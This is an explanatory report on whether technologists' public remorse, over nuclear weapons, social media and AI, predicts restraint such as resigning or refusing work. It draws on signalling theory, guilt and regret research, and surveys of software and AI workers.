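# Does Expressed Remorse Among Technologists Predict Restraint?

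## What would it mean for remorse to predict restraint?

A builder of a technology *expresses remorse* by saying publicly that they regret, or feel guilty about, their part in it. Physicists have done this over nuclear weapons, designers over social media, and computer scientists over artificial intelligence (AI). A builder shows *restraint* by stopping the work, slowing it, narrowing it or declining to take it on. Remorse predicts restraint if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Whether they do matters to anyone who must decide how far to trust a profession to police itself.

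Shaked's newspaper feature *From nuclear fallout to emoji callouts* lists remorseful inventors, from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, to the creators of the AK-47 rifle, the pop-up advertisement, the office cubicle and the labradoodle. The list is partly a joke, but it shows that people use the word "regret" for very different feelings, from a designer's dislike of how offices used his cubicle to a physicist's guilt over the destruction of a city.

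### Remorse, regret, fear and apology

Regret is the broadest of these notions. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, defines it as discomfort at a present or future state of affairs that seems worse than it might have been, given something one values. On this view, a person can regret events they played no part in, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. The philosopher Bernard Williams expressed the thought at the core of regret as "how much better if it had been otherwise", and Scarre defends and develops this formula in *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*.

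Williams also described a narrower feeling called agent-regret. His example is a lorry driver who hits a child despite driving with perfect care. The driver has done nothing wrong, yet Williams expected him to feel something that a bystander would not. Remorse goes further because it involves self-blame. A chemist whose apparently harmless compound turns out to damage the atmosphere is in a similar position to the lorry driver. An engineer who knew what a product would do to its users, and built it anyway, has grounds for remorse. Public statements often leave it unclear whether the speaker's situation is more like the chemist's or the engineer's.

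Whether technologists speak of regret or guilt gives some information about whose harm they have in mind. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 50 people on a university campus to imagine leaving their shoes on a dark bathroom floor. Half imagined tripping over the shoes and breaking a foot, and the other half imagined that their mother did. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt averaged 5.3 when the participant was hurt and 7.8 when the mother was. Regret averaged 6.3 and 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second study, about a stolen bicycle, the wish to apologize was more than twice as strong when the bicycle belonged to the mother. These were small groups imagining household mishaps, so the exact figures matter little. The pattern still suggests caution with a sentence like "I regret building it", because the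 speaker may be sorry for the users or for their own lost years or reputation. "I feel guilty" points more firmly towards harm to others.

Fear is different again, because it concerns something that may still be prevented. According to Shaked, Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, spoke in 2023 of losing sleep over what he had done and told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", but also told a magazine that he had no regrets about developing ChatGPT. He was mostly expressing fear, and counting it as remorse would blur the comparison. The wider term *moral unease* covers remorse about past work, doubt about present work and fear of what the work will lead to.

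Someone can apologize without feeling remorse, or feel it and never say so. Since nobody can inspect the feelings of a dead physicist or a serving executive, a study of this subject has to rely on what people say. Its results therefore apply to people who voice remorse, though some of their silent colleagues will have felt it too.

Forge observes in *Outcomes of Scientific Research* that questions about a scientist's responsibility can look backward, to what the scientist has brought about, or forward, to what the scientist ought to do or avoid. Remorse concerns the past and restraint concerns later conduct, so we need a reason to expect one to lead to the other. Some philosophers think the emotion itself connects them. Richardson discusses Daniel Jacobson's view that the defining function of regret is to make people change their policy, but she doubts it, partly because regret performs that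 function so unreliably. She borrows Rüdiger Bittner's phrase for the familiar alternative, "the self-complacency of feeling terrible and leaving it at that". A remorseful builder who carries on is therefore an anomaly that needs explaining on Jacobson's view, but not on Richardson's, since she thinks nothing about regret guarantees change.

### Six things a builder may do next

People's actions after voicing unease fall into six outcome categories. The first example below is invented, and the others come from Shaked and the history of the atomic bomb.

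| Outcome | Example | Restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An engineer tells a newspaper she is ashamed of an app, then returns to work on it | No |
| Objection inside the organization | Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, warned in 2013 that the company was exploiting human psychology to take up people's time | No |
| Policy advocacy | Altman called for government regulation of AI while his company went on building it | No |
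| Changed research direction | Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, moved to the medical uses of radiation | Yes, if the old work stops or shrinks |
| Refusal or resignation | Harris left Google three years after his warning | Yes |
| Project halted or limited | Dong Nguyen withdrew his mobile game Flappy Bird after more than 50 million downloads | Yes, for whoever made the decision |

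One person can pass through several of these, as Harris did. A builder who asks for rules but keeps building has not held back, so this counts as advocacy rather than restraint. Nor does a scientist who adds a safety project to an unchanged programme of work count as restrained. The distinction is not a judgement of merit, since a campaign for regulation may do more good than a resignation.

The last category also differs from the others because it describes the fate of a project. Nguyen could end Flappy Bird because the game was his, but most technologies have no such owner. Forge remarks that there are still single-author papers but no "single-author technology", because scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs, industrialists, soldiers and politicians all have a share in the result. The bomb project continued after Rotblat left. Every remorseful individual could therefore show restraint without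 any project stopping.

The *replacement argument* holds that refusing to do the work changes nothing because someone else will do it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, gave Shaked a version of it, saying that if one person does not invent something, another will. Even if he is right, the argument concerns only what happens to the technology, and the person who refused still showed restraint.

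### Prediction as a comparison

Suppose a researcher finds that a fifth of remorseful engineers went on to resign or refuse work. That number cannot settle anything until it stands beside the rate for engineers who voiced no remorse. The ratio of the two rates is the *lift*:

lift = P(restraint | remorse) ÷ P(restraint | no remorse)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the numerator is the share of people who showed restraint among those who voiced remorse. A lift of 1 means that expressed remorse carries no information about restraint. Restraint is more common among people who voiced remorse if the lift is above 1, and less common if it is below 1.

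The following table is **invented**, and describes a firm of 1,000 engineers.

| | Showed restraint | Carried on | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced remorse | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Voiced none | 18 | 882 | 900 | 2% |
| All engineers | 38 | 962 | 1,000 | 3.8% |

The lift is 20% divided by 2%, or 10, so an engineer who has voiced remorse is ten times as likely to hold back as one who has not. Few indicators in social science have a lift that high. Yet 80 of the 100 remorseful engineers carried on. "Remorse predicts restraint" is therefore true of this firm if it means that remorseful engineers are more likely than others to hold back, but not if it means that they will probably do so.

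The difference matters to anyone who has to predict what individuals will do. A manager who expected restraint only from people who voiced remorse would be wrong 98 times, about the 80 who voiced it but stayed and the 18 who acted without voicing it. A manager who ignored remorse and expected nobody to hold back would be wrong only 38 times. So even with a lift of 10, using remorse to predict restraint can produce more errors than ignoring it. This happens because of the low *base rate*, meaning how often people in the same position act at all, whether or not they voiced remorse.

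Conversely, most remorseful engineers could stop without being any more likely to stop than their colleagues. If a firm closed its weapons division and 70% of the remorseful engineers left the field along with 70% of everyone else, the lift would be exactly 1, and knowing who was remorseful would not help an observer predict who left.

A high lift also does not show that remorse *caused* the restraint. Wealthy senior people are more likely to be asked for interviews, and they can better afford to walk away. Wealth alone could then produce a lift well above 1. Founders should therefore be compared with founders, and junior staff with junior staff.

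### Who is missing from the history

We have a complete list of the invented firm's engineers, which historians almost never have for real cases. The real cases that survive are mostly the stories that became famous, and fame depends on what people did. This is *selection bias*. Suppose that writers record half of the engineers who voiced remorse and then held back, because a resignation makes a good story, but only one in twenty of those who voiced remorse and kept working. The published cases would then include 10 engineers who held back and 4 who kept working. A careful reader of all 14 would conclude that 71% of remorseful engineers show restraint, when the true figure is 20% (20 of 100). The bias could also run the other way, since reporters like stories about hypocrisy too, so researchers have to work out its direction for each set of cases.

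Nearly everyone on a list like Shaked's is there for having voiced regret, so the list also provides almost no data for the second row of the table. Without a count of silent colleagues, the denominator of the lift is missing. This gap matters most for people who act quietly, because an engineer who turns down a contract and gives family reasons, or a postdoctoral researcher who picks another topic, leaves little for a historian to find. If the invented firm had 90 silent engineers who held back, and a historian could trace only 18 of them, the real lift would be 2 but the historian would report 10. Surveys of ordinary technology workers can fill part of this gap, though they depend on what people are willing to report about themselves.

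"Predict" implies that the remorse comes first, and often it does not. Many builders speak only after they have left, collected their money or finished the job. Rotblat left the bomb project in 1944 and published his own account of the decision about four decades later, while Oppenheimer's best-known expressions of guilt came after the bombs had fallen. In the invented firm, suppose that 12 of the 20 engineers who voiced remorse and showed restraint resigned first and spoke afterwards. They had voiced no remorse when they acted, so they belong in the other row. The remorse row then has 8 cases of restraint out of 88, or 9%, and the other row has 30 out of 912, or 3.3%. The lift falls from 10 to about 2.8.

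Late statements can also make remorse look like a weaker predictor of restraint than it is. According to Shaked, Mikhail Kalashnikov expressed regret over the AK-47 to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church near the end of his life, when he had no career left to give up. Counting him as someone who felt remorse and did nothing would be unfair and would make the data misleading. If 40 of the 80 engineers who "carried on" had in fact retired before they spoke, the rate of restraint among those who still had work to refuse would be 20 out of 60, or a third. A sound count needs the date of the statement, the date of the act, and some evidence that the speaker still had work to refuse.

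### When talk is cheap

Economists have a theory of when to believe what people say, and it applies fairly well to remorse. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines talk as cheap when speaking does not in itself affect the speaker's payoff. Such talk can still be informative. In the paper's example, a company wants to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. If Sally would also prefer the job that matches her ability, she gains nothing by lying, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from her claim. When the speaker has some reason to exaggerate, but not too much, talk can convey a rough version of the truth.

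Remorse can fall anywhere on this range. An engineer is like the first Sally if she tells her manager that weapons work troubles her and wants a transfer that the manager is happy to grant. An executive is closer to the second if seeming troubled will win him public admiration and perhaps gentler treatment from legislators, because he has the same reason to voice remorse whether or not he plans to change anything. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, so even the executive's remorse may be slightly informative.

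Audiences do look for signs of effort, and one sign they respond to is word length. Lev‐Ari (2025), in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, compared 50 apologies on social media with ten other posts by the same person and found that the words in the apologies were about one letter longer. In a second study, 49 readers ranked near-identical apologies and judged those with longer words more apologetic. Typing "genuinely" instead of "really" takes little effort, so the result is a reason not to judge a technologist's sincerity by the prose of the statement.

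A signal is trustworthy when it costs more for those who would be faking it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed this with a market in which employers cannot observe ability. Low-ability workers are worth 1 to an employer and high-ability workers 2. Education does not affect their output, but *y* units of it cost a low-ability worker *y* and a high-ability worker only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. High-ability workers will get the education, because they pay 0.75 to gain 1, but low-ability workers will not, because they would pay 1.5 for the same gain. Education then separates the two groups, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of ability. If the requirement were only 0.5 units, both groups would meet it, and it would reveal nothing about ability. In this example, the requirement separates the groups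 only if it is between 1 and 2 units.

For remorse, the equivalent of education is whatever the speaker gives up. Resigning and forfeiting half a fortune is a large sacrifice for someone who would rather have stayed, and a much smaller one for someone who could no longer stand the work. An interview takes either of them an afternoon, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, applied similar reasoning to guilt itself. Their simulated players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Players sometimes betray by accident. "Guilt-prone" players then apologize and return to cooperation, while "fakers" apologize and betray again. If each apology lowers the apologizer's payoff, the guilt-prone player takes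 that loss once for a long run of cooperation, while the faker takes it again for each short gain. Guilty apology was more likely to evolve where the same players met many times, where apologizing reduced the payoff by a small or moderate amount, and where guilt was hard to fake. Because repeated meetings matter, the model gives less reason to trust a departing executive who apologizes to the world in a single interview than a scientist who will face the same colleagues for twenty years.

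Costs can also fall at different times. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, distinguishes four sorts of costly signal in its work on how governments and companies reveal their intentions over AI. Carried over to individuals, they look like this:

- *Tying hands*: a researcher signs a public pledge to refuse certain grants, and will lose face if she breaks it.
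- *Sunk costs*: an engineer resigns and forfeits shares at once.
- *Instalment costs*: a laboratory head turns down the same funder year after year.
- *Reducible costs*: a physicist retrains as a biologist, which is expensive now but may pay for itself later.

A pledge is the easiest of these to observe early and the easiest to go back on, so it needs following up.

Even a sincere signal that involves real sacrifice can fail to predict behaviour, because people change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the "type shift" problem. The paper is about whether the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of signalling treat the sender's character as fixed, but governments replace their personnel, and the people who remain revise their aims. The paper also describes a "power shift" problem,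 in which a sacrifice that seems large today looks trivial beside what the sender could later gain by breaking the promise. Both problems can arise in a career. A young researcher may sincerely vow never to do military work, but have different priorities at fifty with a laboratory to fund. A founder may sincerely pledge caution when the company is worth little, then find that keeping the pledge means giving up far more money once the company is worth billions.

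### Exit and voice

Much of the difference among the six outcomes comes from a choice that the economist Albert Hirschman described in 1970. A person unhappy with an organization can leave it, which he called *exit*, or try to change it from within, which he called *voice*. Objecting to a manager is voice, and resigning is exit. Policy advocacy is voice used outside the organization, and a scientist who drops one line of research but keeps the same employer has partly exited.

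In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that looks back on his book of the same name, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit, or leaving, as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back. He had assumed that voice, or speaking up, would take time, effort and sometimes money. This account fits a customer changing brands better than an engineer, who may have to give up a salary, shares, or access to the only equipment on which the work is possible. Hirschman did acknowledge that exit can require sacrifice for reasons other than loyalty. He also came to qualify his view of voice, after the protests of 1970 that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University reminded him that people do not always experience speaking up as a burden.

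If speaking out can be its own reward, it is weaker evidence that the speaker would make a larger sacrifice. But people who quit also lose their say inside the company, a drawback that no measure of personal sacrifice captures. Harris stayed at Google for three years after his warning and, by Shaked's account, changed nothing. He then left and joined the designer Aza Raskin in campaigning against the industry from outside.

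## Does feeling guilty change what people do next?

Psychologists can choose a group of people, measure how guilty each one feels, and see what they do next. They have often done this with offenders, who are a poor substitute for physicists and software engineers, but these studies do allow a comparison between people who feel guilty and people who don't. Historians of technology can rarely make that comparison because they can rarely count the builders who felt no remorse.

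### Guilt, shame and reoffending

Psychologists usually separate guilt, the feeling of having done a bad thing, from shame, the feeling of being a bad person. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* gives a common reason for expecting guilt to change conduct more than shame does: one kind of act is easier to correct than a whole character. But according to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, guilt can lead people either to repair the harm or to punish themselves, and shame can lead them either to withdraw or to try harder. An inventor who torments himself in interviews may therefore sincerely feel guilty without doing anything to repair the harm.

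Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt and to shame soon after they entered jail. The researchers interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates more prone to guilt reoffended less in that year. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending overall, because it had two opposing associations with it. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people, and those who blamed others reoffended more, but shame without the blame was associated with less reoffending. The study measured a disposition, so an inmate could score high on guilt without ever having apologized for a crime.

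*Remorse, Psychopathology, Psychopathic Characteristics, and Recidivism among Adolescent Offenders* (Spice, 2013) followed 97 young people on probation in British Columbia. Guilt was again associated with less reoffending, and shame with more. Guilt also improved on predictions from the "remorse" ratings in existing assessments, which suggests that those ratings miss something.

*The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (2016), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 25 studies, is the best source for the size of the effect. It gives a correlation of −0.28 between guilt and delinquency, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. If half the people in a group were guilt-prone and half were delinquent, a correlation of that size would mean that about 36% of the guilt-prone people were delinquent, compared with 64% of the others. The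 correlation for shame was −0.13, so on average shame also went with slightly less delinquency, contrary to Spice's result.

Guilt may not cause the better behaviour, since a person's upbringing could produce both. Testing this would require raising guilt in one group of offenders and comparing them with another group. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth* (2023) looked for such experiments with young offenders and found none. It did find programmes that taught moral judgement. These improved the young people's judgement by 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are), but the effect on reoffending was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

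### Remorse in court

Judges have to interpret the remorse that defendants show. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) describe a widespread belief that genuine remorse is a sign of rehabilitation, but add that observers may disagree about whether a defendant is sincere. Defendants also have a reason to fake remorse, since a convincing display may shorten their sentence.

There is little evidence for the belief that remorseful offenders are less likely to reoffend. Dandawate, Kalebic and colleagues (2019), in *Remorse in psychotic violent offenders*, searched for studies that measured remorse or guilt about a particular offence and then tracked reoffending. They found two, and neither tested remorse shown to a judge.

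The larger study followed 1,243 young men in six north German prisons. Of those who felt guilt but no shame after four weeks inside, 54% had no new conviction after release, compared with 40% of those who felt shame but no guilt. The ratio of these rates, 1.35, compares men who felt guilty with men who felt ashamed, rather than with men who felt neither, so it is not a lift. The share of men who reported no guilt rose from 30% after four weeks to 48% after eight weeks and 61% close to release, and losses from the sample did not explain the rise. The other study covered 57 young men in Swedish residential homes and found no overall link between guilt and reoffending, although with so few people it could easily have missed one.

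Dandawate and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak for courts to rely on. They also cite interviews with 32 experienced Connecticut judges, each of whom could describe a personal method for recognizing remorse, but the methods were inconsistent with one another. A reader judging an inventor's sincerity from a magazine profile has less to go on than those judges did.

### Regret felt in advance

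A builder who expects to regret a project may hold back before doing anything regrettable. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) pooled 81 studies, with 45,618 participants, on expected regret about health choices such as skipping a vaccination or driving too fast. Anticipated regret correlated at 0.50 with what people intended to do and at 0.29 with what they did. A smaller meta-analysis, *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (2007), found correlations of 0.47 and 0.28.

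The drop between intention and action is worrying for anyone who relies on statements. People who expected to regret doing something were also less likely to intend it, and this link was stronger when the harm was less than a year away (a correlation of −0.53) than when it was further off (−0.37). The results for behaviour leaned the same way, but the difference could have been due to chance. It made no detectable difference whether the harm would fall on the person or on someone else, which is mildly encouraging, though the "someone else" was typically a child or a patient, not a stranger.

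Asking people to think about regret does not seem to make them more likely to act. *Regrets?* (2016) summarizes three large trials, including one on organ donation with 14,500 members of the public and one with 856 women who had missed a breast-screening appointment. None increased the behaviour it targeted. In the organ-donation trial, people who anticipated more regret were more likely to register, as the Chief Scientist Office reported in *A Randomised Controlled Trial to Test if a Simple Anticipated Regret Manipulation…* (2013). But among people not already registered, 4.5% of those who answered questions about regret signed up within six months, compared with 6.4% of those who received no questionnaire. The questions may have prompted negative thoughts about donation.

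Research on attitudes in general has found the same gap. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. Intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so people do act on their views, but their behaviour changes less than their intentions.

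### Can voicing guilt replace acting on it?

Confessing guilt may make people less likely to act on it. *Moral licensing* is the proposed effect by which one good deed or statement makes a person feel freer to act badly later. In an early experiment, reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), participants who had been given the chance to reject crudely sexist statements were afterwards more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. On this account, an executive who has spoken movingly about a product's harms has shown that he has a conscience, and can return to work on the product with less discomfort.

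*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated a modest licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. That estimate is probably too high, since published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for publication bias in two ways and got estimates of −0.05 and 0.18. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg had also tried to repeat a well-known experiment in which writing about one's own good traits reduced donations to charity. All three attempts failed, with 105, 150 and 940 participants. Licensing may happen in some settings, but the evidence is too weak to make it the standard explanation for why remorseful people carry on.

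An admission of fault also may not earn a licence, since the speaker is confessing to a bad deed. How the speaker describes the deed may matter more. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* cites Conway and Peetz, who found that people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms went on to make amends, while those who recalled one abstractly tended to act consistently with it. "I designed the feature that kept children awake" would then be a better sign of restraint than "we in this industry have made mistakes".

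The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a different explanation. He argued that people punish themselves for breaking their own moral standards, but can switch this self-punishment off. He called this *moral disengagement* and described eight ways people do it. The invented examples below all involve one company that sells facial-recognition cameras to the police.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
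| Moral justification | An engineer tells herself that the cameras exist to find missing children |
| Euphemistic labelling | The weekly report calls a wrongful arrest an "edge case" |
| Advantageous comparison | A manager points out that a rival company sells to dictators |
| Displacement of responsibility | A developer says that the client chose the error rate |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Forty people each wrote a small part, and none thinks of the result as his own |
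| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Nobody asks what happened to the people whom the system misidentified |
| Dehumanization | Staff call the people in the footage "objects" |
| Attribution of blame | A salesman says that the arrested man should have stayed away from the protest |

The replacement argument can serve the same purpose.

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) tested the theory in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* by questioning staff at prisons in three southern American states. Members of the execution teams were the most morally disengaged, and staff who supported the families and the condemned prisoners were the least. The comparison cannot show whether disengagement made the job possible or resulted from it. It does suggest how conscientious people can keep doing a task that troubles them by dividing it among themselves. A technologist who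 expresses guilt has not disengaged completely, but an apology can still contain some of these devices, such as the claim that "none of us could have known."

By contrast, other research has found that speaking publicly makes people more likely to act. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*, Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) asked some students to record a speech urging others to use condoms and to recall times they had failed to use them. Afterwards, 83% of these students bought condoms, while only a third to a half did among students who had done just one of the two tasks or had only read the information. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, remorseful technologists do something very similar when they advocate a standard they remember breaking.

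The field evidence is more modest. Baca-Motes, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change*, found that hotel guests who made a specific promise to reuse towels, and received a lapel pin to mark it, were over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel. But publicity can also reduce effort. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, found that students who wanted to become a certain kind of person, such as a good lawyer, worked less towards that goal when someone else noticed their intention to work towards it. The researchers' explanation was that recognition had already given the students some of the identity they wanted.

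The hotel guests had promised a specific act they could do that evening, while the law students gained recognition for who they hoped to be. People who express remorse in public are often more like the law students, because they tell the audience about their character without naming an act that anyone could check.

### From prisoners to AI developers

The prison findings probably carry over to technologists in direction, but the correlations may be weaker. A burglar knows whose house he broke into and has a legal incentive to stop, whereas an engineer's work is legal and well paid, hundreds of colleagues share the responsibility, and the people it harms are strangers who may not suffer for years. The findings on anticipated regret suggest that distance weakens the link between regret and intention. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* reviews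 interviews with offenders which suggest that contact with victims can strengthen guilt, but most engineers never meet the people their products hurt. However, many offenders return to crime through addiction or poverty, and a well-paid engineer has more freedom to follow her conscience, which could strengthen the link between guilt and restraint.

Some direct evidence on professionals comes from *Bright and Dark Imagining*. In 2018 and 2019, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 64 people who were developing AI and five executives, for about an hour each. They studied how people think about harms that might arise long after the work is finished. About half of the interviewees mainly engaged in what the researchers call bright imagining, picturing a future full of benefits, and about 30% mainly in dark imagining, picturing harms as concrete and close. Most did some of each.

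Whether developers' imagining was mostly bright or dark depended partly on what had surprised them at work. Technical surprises, such as a chess program making a move its author had not expected, happened constantly and encouraged bright imagining. Dark imagining tended to begin when developers met users or people from other fields. One man building a healthcare robot saw fear in the eyes of the people who first tried it, and after that he cared more about making the robot easy to live with than about its accuracy. His experience fits the research on offenders who meet their victims.

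Developers in the bright frame of mind mostly left moral questions to others. A computer science professor said he tried to leave them "to the actual experts", and another developer thought that AI would displace workers too slowly for him to feel very guilty. These remarks look like displaced responsibility and minimized consequences. Hagtvedt and colleagues disagree, because the same developers welcomed regulation and set rules of their own. They have a point, but there was little regulation for developers to rely on when the interviews took place.

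Imagining dark outcomes more often led developers to change the work itself. One made his game-design program wait for a human artist, sometimes for a week, so that it could never replace people. Another moved his research into AI safety. Both showed restraint as this report defines it, the first by slowing and narrowing his system and the second by changing direction. Guilt was not always the motive. A developer of navigation software said, "It wasn't a sensation of guilt. It was more a feeling of responsibility". Some optimists also showed restraint. One refused to work on military AI, and another kept away from advertising.

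The interviews cannot be used to estimate how much remorse raises the chance of restraint, because Hagtvedt and colleagues recruited only people still working in AI, which excluded anyone whose unease had already driven them out, and relied on developers' own accounts of what they had done. The study also leaves open which approach reduces harm more. But *Creating Artificial Intelligence* (Hagtvedt, 2019), the dissertation from which the study grew, offers an explanation of why troubled people stay. Most of the interviewees had mixed feelings about what they were making, and most dealt with them by setting limits on their own work. The limits eased their fear, though not completely, and this let them commit more fully to building AI.

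## How often do technology workers act on moral doubts?

A survey of a whole workforce can include people who had doubts but carried on and people who never had doubts, as well as those who acted. Researchers have surveyed software developers in California, technology workers in Britain and computer science students in North America. All three surveys provide a denominator, but none gives the figures needed to calculate a lift.

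### What Californian developers said they would do

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, conducted by the research firm RIWI. Over half said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, though they may never have said so in public.

The next question was what the developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms in their work, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Of those who answered, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Escalating means objecting to someone more senior, which is not yet restraint. So at most 26% would decline the work, and the share may be a good deal lower.

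Developers at social media and advertising-technology firms were the most willing to build potentially harmful features. Over half of the social media employees chose the answer "I would do it without significant objection", although nearly 90% of them had seen political or ideological bias enter their firm's algorithms or content. Miklian and Hoelscher suspect that these employees tell themselves the task is beneficial or inevitable. Alternatively, developers who would mind such work may avoid social media firms or have already left them, in which case the low rate of refusal partly reflects earlier restraint. Miklian and Hoelscher do not report how many social media employees they surveyed, so a few respondents could have shifted the percentages.

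Some of the regret in the sample probably involves no self-blame. About 15% of the developers worked on products meant to support democracy, such as online voting systems and fact-checking tools. Of those developers, 68% had seen their product unintentionally undermine the ideals it was supposed to serve. A developer in that position may regret the result without thinking she should have refused the job.

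Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty and the replacement argument, but these are the researchers' interpretations, and the developers did not rank them. The trade publication IT Brew asked two company founders about the findings. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software firm, pointed to the fear of not finding another job and to salaries that can reach seven figures, at which point "you're gonna turn your head to a lot of things". Rob Howard, a developer for twenty years, was more hopeful, saying that many organizations will move someone off a project they object to. Workers who quietly transfer in this way can show restraint while giving up almost nothing.

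### How many of the regretful developers would refuse?

The October 2025 version of the article gives the two totals separately. It does not show how many of the regretful developers were among the 26%, which is the number needed to tell whether regret predicts refusal. The totals still put limits on it. If *r* is the share of developers who felt regret and *f* is the share who would refuse or escalate, then

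max(0, r + f − 1) ÷ r ≤ P(refuse | regret) ≤ min(r, f) ÷ r

"Max" means the larger of the two values in brackets, and "min" means the smaller. If *r* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.26, the refusal rate among regretful developers must be between 0 and 52%.

If 50 of 100 developers felt regret and 26 would refuse, the share of regretful developers who would refuse could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the refusers felt regret, to 52%, if all of them did. The rows in this table are invented, but each fits the published totals.

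| Regretful developers who would refuse | Other developers who would refuse | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 (0%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 0 |
| 13 of 50 (26%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 1 |
| 17 of 50 (34%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 1.9 |
| 24 of 50 (48%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 12 |
| 26 of 50 (52%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | No finite value |

So the totals don't show whether regret predicts refusal. Regretful developers could be twelve times as likely as their colleagues to refuse, equally likely, or less likely.

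The same totals make it very likely, though not certain, that most of the regretful developers would build the feature. The 52% ceiling on their refusal rate applies only if exactly half of the developers felt regret, and the true share was over half. If it was 60%, the ceiling falls to 43%. Reaching the ceiling would also require every refuser to have regrets, which is hard to believe. Sampling error could shift the 26% overall refusal rate by about four points either way, but the conclusion remains very likely.

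Even a full breakdown would have a weakness, because the two questions are about different things. A developer who regrets making a game too addictive may have no objection to surveillance. Miklian and Hoelscher have offered their full dataset for open use, so another researcher could at least replace the invented rows with a real row.

### What British technology workers remembered doing

An older British survey asked about conduct instead of intentions. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reported the results for Doteveryone, a think tank that campaigned for responsible technology. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK technology workers in February and March 2019. Of these, 287 (28%) had experienced decisions about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. They mentioned addictive features, poor testing, excessive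 monitoring and job losses from automation.

The 287 respondents then said what they had done about it, and could give more than one answer. Only 10% had done nothing, while 51% had raised the matter with colleagues, 47% had raised it with a manager or the human resources department, and 29% had reported it to an external body. Eighteen per cent, or 53 people, had left a company as a result.

Miller and Coldicutt emphasize that the vast majority acted, which is true if talking to a colleague counts as acting. Resignation is the only one of these responses that amounts to restraint, and 18% reported it. That figure probably understates restraint somewhat, because the published figures have no category for people who stayed at the company but turned down the task. The sample would also have excluded anyone who had left the technology industry.

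Other features of the survey push the figure up. The question covered every such occasion the respondent had mentioned, so workers with long careers had more chances to have left at least once. People also change jobs for several reasons at once, and someone who resigned over both low pay and a dubious product may remember resigning only over the product. Ipsos MORI put the follow-up question only to the 287, so the survey doesn't show how often the other 723 left their jobs, or how much harmful decisions added to ordinary turnover.

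Many of those who stayed may have had no reason to leave, so staying does not prove that a worker ignored their conscience. Among the workers who reported a concern, inside the company or outside it, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily. Since 10% of the 287 did nothing, at most 90% reported a concern, and at most about 54 people had one that was not resolved satisfactorily. That is almost exactly the number who left. They may not be the same people, since someone can resign without complaining first. But if most of the resignations came from workers whose complaints had failed, then resigning was common among those who still had something to object to.

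The figures were higher for AI workers. Of these, 59% had seen a potentially harmful decision, and 27% of that group had left a company over it, or 16% of all the AI workers surveyed. Miller and Coldicutt do not state how many AI workers took part. If there were 100, the 27% would be a share of 59 people, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, wide enough to include the 18% for technology workers in general. Among AI workers who reported concerns, 93% had them resolved, so companies ignoring concerns does not easily explain the higher rate of leaving. The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and the profession was smaller and different then.

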